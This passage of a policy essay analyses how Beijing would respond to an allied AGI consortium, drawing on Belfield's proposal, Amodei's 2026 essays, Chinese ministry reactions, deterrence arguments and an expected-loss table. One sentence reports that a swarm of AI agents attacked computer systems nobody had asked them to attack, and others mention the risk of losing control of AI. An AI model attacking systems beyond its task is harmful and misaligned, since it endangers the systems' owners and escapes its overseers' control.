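4. They absorb the remaining private and national projects. Nobody bans private development, but chipmakers sell their best chips to the joint project first, and perhaps only to it.
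5. They reach monitoring agreements with adversaries.

American security agencies would protect the clusters, which would be in the United States. Belfield expects Washington to make the final decisions after consulting its partners, who could complain or leave. The main reason to share the cost is that by 2030 the largest training run might need tens of millions of chips, five gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars.

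The most prominent proposal of 2026 called for AI companies to slow down instead. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, argued that this was necessary because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. It proposed three steps: AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as they could verify compliance.

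This plan involves the same coalition as the entente proposed in 2024 but calls for less haste. Amodei still wanted to deny China chips. So did Anthropic, which argued in a May 2026 policy paper that democracies must lead in AI and that their main task was to avoid helping the Chinese Communist Party catch up.

### What Beijing heard

Amodei published the September essay on a Saturday, and Beijing had responded by Monday. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that the response came from the foreign ministry. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) says the ministry called the essay's warning about China fearmongering. However, Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) attributes the sharpest remark, that the essay was "further proof that the US is pursuing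 technological hegemony in AI", to the commerce ministry. Both ministries may have commented.

The ministry used the word "proof" although Amodei holds no public office. As Stan observes, it treated an executive's blog post as if it were White House policy. Beijing may therefore see less difference between a private laboratory and a state project than an American would.

*Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a Global Times report reprinted by People's Daily, quotes more specific objections from Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, saw a contradiction in the essay, in which Amodei accepted that slowing AI would eventually require China's cooperation, yet wanted to restrict China's chips, computing power and models and to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with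 China's open models. Liu Shaoshan, who directs robotics research at an institute in Shenzhen, argued that once people describe AI as the technology that will determine national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company stops being an ordinary business and becomes "strategic infrastructure".

Global Times chose these experts, so they are not a representative sample of Chinese opinion. Xiang's objection is fair, though, and it would apply even more to a consortium. Most of Amodei's essay was about slowing American AI down, which should have pleased Beijing, but the Chinese response was mostly about chips. A consortium that advertised its safety work while denying China chips could expect a similar response.

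Beijing's response was also limited to words. Nine days later Xi arrived in Washington for his state visit, and the two governments agreed on their AI incident channel.

### The case that the damage is done

Belfield comes close to arguing that the partnership would add little to Beijing's existing view of US AI policy as containment. Belfield writes that it would extend a situation in which chip restrictions already keep China from competing at the cutting edge, and that "Adversaries would be likely to critique it, as they critique the export controls." But the next sentence adds that adversaries could feel threatened if advanced AI endangered their security, sovereignty or regimes, which is the beginning of an argument that the partnership would alarm Beijing further.

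Some American advocates of a large lead make a related claim, that Beijing is already competing as hard as it can. If so, a consortium can't make it try harder. Chhabra (2025), a former White House official who now works for Anthropic, told a Senate committee that the Party knows where it is behind and "is mobilizing vast national resources to try to catch up and surpass us". Chhabra wanted the United States and its allies to keep "as large of a lead as possible", almost exactly Sullivan's phrase from 2022.

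Neither writer develops the argument at length. A stronger version than either would go beyond what Beijing thinks of American intentions:

1. The chip controls were about AGI from the start, at least in part. Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, traces them largely to two sources, one of which is "compute governance", the idea of governing AI by controlling the computing power it needs.
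2. Washington has openly sought the largest possible lead since 2022.
3. American companies are trying to build AGI now, and Beijing regards them as instruments of the American state.
4. So Chinese leaders already expect a hostile United States to have AGI, and a consortium would change only who signs the cheques.

This argument avoids the weakest premise of the simpler one, that China's response depends only on what its leaders think of American intentions. In this version, danger also matters, but Beijing has already taken it into account. The argument therefore depends on its third step and on whether Chinese leaders believe that AGI is coming.

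### The case for a new kind of threat

Most writers who expect escalation base their argument on how much power superintelligence would give the state that controlled it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state close to a monopoly on superintelligence would threaten every other state's survival, so its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They could begin with spying, move on to cyberattacks that ruin training runs, and in the extreme case strike data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. It opposes a US Manhattan Project for AGI because such a plan assumes that China would accept permanent inferiority, or the risk of everyone's death, without trying to stop the project.

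Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the stronger the case for racing to superintelligence, the more dangerous the race. A race makes sense only if superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage, but in that case the losing side has strong reasons to attack before the race ends. They add that racing raises the risk of losing control of the AI, and that a winning government could use the same power against its own citizens.

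Tegmark thinks the decisive danger is loss of control and calls the entente a "suicide race", in which both sides lose if either one finishes. Tegmark proposes instead that each country adopt safety standards out of self-interest, allow AI tools that people can control, and hold back AGI until someone can show that it is safe. Tegmark says little about China's response, but argues that if the West pursues the entente, that "virtually guarantees that China will too".

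That last claim is about racing compared with not racing, so it doesn't settle what a consortium would add to a race that American companies are already running. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of Katzke and Futerman's objection, which applies to any project that might win, whoever owns it.

Rendall and colleagues argue that the danger might be worse than in past arms races because nobody can count AI capability the way spies and satellites count missiles, and the available tests are often wrong. Two governments could look at the same project and reach opposite conclusions about who was ahead. Some analysts also worry that very capable AI could cancel a country's nuclear deterrent by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers or by making missile defence reliable. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this, because countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's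 efforts. Rendall and colleagues reply that even an unfounded fear could make governments quick to shoot in a crisis.

They also criticise Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who in 2024 urged the United States to race ahead and then negotiate from strength. They write that he seemed to assume China would not launch a preventive war while it was losing the race, and that Washington could afterwards intimidate or disarm it with acceptable consequences.

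The sabotage argument has good replies. Cyberattacks might only delay a large project, and a strike on American data centres would be an act of war against a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues share this doubt, although they recall that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962. China is more likely to respond with heavier spying, a faster programme of its own, pressure on the weaker members of the consortium, and rare earth controls.

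### What would be new about a consortium

A consortium might differ from present policy in several ways, and the replies to them are not equally convincing.

No official text has promised permanent superiority through AGI, but Sullivan, Bessent and Trump have all come close, and Wang Yi has already complained about "unilateral absolute advantage". If a consortium's founding declaration openly aimed for decisive advantage, it would be less new than it sounds and would mainly make Wang's complaint easier to prove.

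State commitment would matter more. A private company may run out of money, lose customers or, as Amodei suggested, decide to slow down. A project funded by several parliaments would be harder to stop, and its failure would embarrass every government involved. This might worry Beijing, although governments also cancel projects.

Pooling allied resources would be new if it came with a monopoly on chips. China has reacted most strongly to measures that immediately hurt its companies, and a rule that reserved the best chips for the consortium would do that. It would also hurt other countries, which might make it easier for Beijing to recruit objectors.

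Taiwan is the most obvious problem with Belfield's membership list. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, so a consortium would want Taiwan to join. But Beijing claims Taiwan as Chinese territory, and Xi has told both Biden and Trump that it is a red line. If Taiwan's government joined the United States and Japan as a founding member of a strategic project, Beijing would probably respond harshly, whatever the project's purpose.

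Belfield points out that the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress and the vice president, whereas a joint AGI project would need public debate in several countries and could hardly conceal a large training run. But it would also need extreme security. Staff might work in windowless rooms without their own phones, and Washington would protect the trained models from China's best spies. Beijing would know that the project existed and roughly how big it was, but not how close it was to succeeding, which may be the worst combination for a nervous government.

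The last difference is that China would face a deadline to respond if AGI gave its owner a decisive lead. Beijing could still bargain, copy or sabotage until then, but afterwards it would have to trust whoever controlled the system. The United States could promise not to abuse its lead, but nothing would enforce that promise once it was ahead. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it can lead to war between governments that would both prefer a deal.

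The strongest part of the escalation case is that Beijing could face a date after which it can no longer catch up. This argument doesn't require any change in Beijing's opinion of Washington, since even a fairly trusted rival could change its mind or elect a new president after that date. The best reply is that nobody knows when the date is. A leader who has heard for years that AGI is two years away may reasonably do nothing about it, and if spies can copy the winning system quickly, there may be no such date.

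### Adding stakes to the belief

In the earlier sum, one hostile act took a leader who was 90 percent sure of containment to about 96 percent. That counted only belief. To add the stakes, put the harm on an invented scale. Let 10 be what China loses if Washington means to contain it and has today's tools, and let 100 be what it loses if Washington means to contain it and has a decisive lead in AGI. Assume, for simplicity, that a United States with no wish to contain China does it no harm. The expected loss is the probability of containment times the harm:

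- Before the consortium: 0.90 × 10 = 9.
- After it: 0.96 × 100 = 96.

The expected loss rises by 87. If only the belief had changed, it would have risen by 0.6, to 0.96 × 10 = 9.6. If only the stake had changed, it would have risen by 81, to 0.90 × 100 = 90. The other 5.4 comes from the two changing together. Nearly all the extra fear comes from the stake, which the simple argument that Beijing is already convinced leaves out.

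These numbers overstate the escalation case, however, because they assume that the consortium is certain to produce decisive AGI and that American companies would never have done so without it. The table relaxes both assumptions. If there is a 10 percent chance of decisive AGI, for example, the average harm is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 10 = 19, and multiplying by 0.96 gives 18.2.

| Chance of decisive American AGI without a consortium | Chance with one | Expected loss before | Expected loss after | Rise |
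|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 9.0 | 96.0 | 87.0 |
| 0% | 10% | 9.0 | 18.2 | 9.2 |
| 0% | 1% | 9.0 | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 80% | 57.6 | 78.7 | 21.1 |
| 100% | 100% | 90.0 | 96.0 | 6.0 |

Chinese leaders who dismiss AGI have little to fear from a joint project to build it, and those who are certain that American companies will build it anyway are already alarmed. For both groups, the argument holds that Beijing already sees US policy as containment, so a joint project would add little provocation. The argument fails for leaders who think AGI is possible and that a consortium would make American success noticeably more likely.

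A rise in expected loss doesn't necessarily lead Beijing to respond, because responding brings losses of its own. Suppose Beijing could halve its expected loss by a drastic step, such as blockading Taiwan or sabotaging data centres, but the step itself would cause a loss of 30 on the same scale. The step is worth taking only if the expected loss is above 60. In the fourth row, a fairly modest rise from 57.6 to 78.7 takes the expected loss past that point. In the second row, the expected loss doubles but stays below 60, so the step still isn't worth taking. In the last row, the expected loss is above 60 even before the rise, so Beijing should have acted already.

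Beijing has not taken any such step. So either the last row does not describe its leaders, or they think drastic action would hurt China too much or achieve too little. In the second case, they would probably think the same after a consortium formed and limit their response to protests, spying and mineral controls.

### Do China's leaders expect AGI?

In April 2023 the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making group of about two dozen people, told officials to take the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng* seriously and to guard against its risks. The phrase translates as "general artificial intelligence". A Party text in Chinese is ordinarily good evidence, but this phrase can also mean general-purpose AI such as a chatbot. That milder meaning fits the context well, since the meeting took place five months after ChatGPT appeared.

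Most of China's published policy since then has concerned the use of AI. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for how widely the economy should adopt it. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has the secrecy and tight controls of the early nuclear age. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studied the idea that China is racing to superintelligence and found it "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

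Beijing's treatment of the H200 suggests the same thing. A government that expected the most important contest in history to end within a few years would be unlikely to keep the best available chips from its own AI companies to help its chipmakers. It might do so if it expected a long contest in which supply mattered more than speed.

Beijing's view of advanced AI began to change in 2026. Claude Mythos alarmed officials, Xi devoted a quarter of his July speech to AI safety, and regulators blocked the sale of Manus and proposed export controls on the largest models. These costly actions show that the government now sees advanced AI as something to guard, but not that it expects one decisive breakthrough.

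The White House's use of "superintelligence" when announcing the AI incident channel is weak evidence of Beijing's views, because the word is Trump's name for AI in general. In the Chinese accounts of the 2026 summits, Xi and Wang Yi spoke of AI rather than superintelligence. A Party document that used the Chinese term, *chaoji zhineng*, and discussed what a rival's lead in superintelligence would mean for China would be far better evidence.

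Chinese companies speak more openly. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, named superintelligence as the ultimate goal. A year later a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek engineer, spread widely in China. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026) translates parts of it. Liu, who writes the low-level code that makes chips run efficiently, expected AI to match this work within six months to a year, and compared the industry to an arms race that nobody could leave unilaterally. One engineer's view doesn't show what the Politburo thinks, but officials now talk regularly to the heads of these companies and are likely to hear some of the companies' expectations.

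On this evidence, the leaders are probably in the middle rows. They seem to take powerful AI seriously as a source of wealth, military strength and danger, but they don't act as though a single date will decide everything. This seems to weaken the argument that they are already convinced, and their expectations are still rising.

### Private laboratories as the baseline

An American consortium would replace or absorb companies that are already trying to build AGI, so its effect on Beijing depends on how much the Chinese government fears those companies now.

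AI companies have already given Beijing reasons for alarm. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* said that AI models "are now tools of global and national strategic consequence" and that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" was likely if progress continued for only another year or two. A statement three months later said that AI had begun to improve itself, which Rendall and colleagues expect to raise the risk of war. Beijing responded by accusing Amodei of exaggeration, and then held a summit. Perhaps its leaders didn't believe him because he had a product to sell. They would find it harder to dismiss a consortium of governments on those grounds.

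Some of the distrust is directed at the companies themselves. Liu Shengyu feared a future in which a few technology companies controlled the best AI and everyone else had only weak versions, and wrote "I don't trust Anthropic or OpenAI" to supply the most advanced AI cheaply and openly. Someone with this worry might prefer a consortium, because elected governments would share control, or might see it as the same few companies with military backing.

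Private companies also leak, which helps China. They sell access worldwide, which lets Chinese groups try to distil their models. Belfield notes that in 2024 no AI company could reliably keep out criminal gangs, let alone a capable state. If Chinese leaders expect to stay a few months behind by copying, private American AGI is bad for them but not disastrous. A consortium with military-grade security would remove that reassurance. This may be the largest practical difference between private AGI and a consortium, and the strong version of the argument that Beijing is already convinced of containment doesn't account for it.

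Belfield nevertheless judges that an allied partnership would be more peaceful and less adversarial than private companies, and that a purely American project would be the worst of the three. Companies are under commercial pressure to rush, whereas a project with a clear lead could be more careful. But that lead would also frighten people outside the project. The ranking is Belfield's own judgement and doesn't rest on Chinese sources.

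### Designs that would change the answer

Chinese membership would do the most to change how Beijing sees the project, but it is also the hardest change to arrange. Belfield rules it out because the risk of spying is too high. The 2024 entente proposal offered adversaries a way in on condition that they gave up competing, which in Beijing would sound like an invitation to surrender. Washington made a rather similar offer in 1946, when the Baruch Plan proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority while the United States kept its bombs until the controls were working. Moscow refused. A credible path for China would need conditions it could meet, such as accepting inspections, and a date for applying to join that fell before the project had produced anything decisive. Offering that path would make the project slower and riskier for the allies.

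Making the project civilian would help only a limited amount. A civilian agency could look better than Amodei's "stick" and would be easier for Southeast Asian governments to accept, but a system that can do nearly all intellectual work can also plan military campaigns and write cyberweapons. Washington made a similar argument about Chinese technology to justify the 2022 chip rule, and Chinese officials would certainly make it about this project.

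Governments could share safety results without giving up much, and they have done something similar before. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it did not want Moscow to have an accident. Belfield suggests giving adversaries redacted risk assessments and test results, along with notice of when a training run will start and how much computing power it will use. This would make Beijing less likely to mistake an ordinary run for the decisive one, but it would not address the larger fear that the AI would work as its owners intended.

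Allied vetoes might do more. If Japan, Britain or the Netherlands could block hostile use of the system, a decisive American lead would be less dangerous to China. Suppose vetoes cut the harm in the fourth row of the table from 100 to 70. With an 80 percent chance of success, the average harm is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 10 = 58, and the expected loss is about 55.7. That is slightly less than the 57.6 Beijing started with, even though Beijing is now surer of containment and the project is more likely to succeed. Belfield's design doesn't include such vetoes, because Washington keeps the final decision. Allies could threaten to leave, but a member that left after the system was finished would have little to withhold.

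The founders could also leave out the parts that would do China the most immediate harm. They could buy chips without reserving all the best ones, and keep TSMC as a supplier without making Taiwan's government a member. Beijing still wouldn't like the project, but each change would remove a reason to retaliate in the first week, and so the chance that a dispute over chips or Taiwan would shape all later dealings with China.
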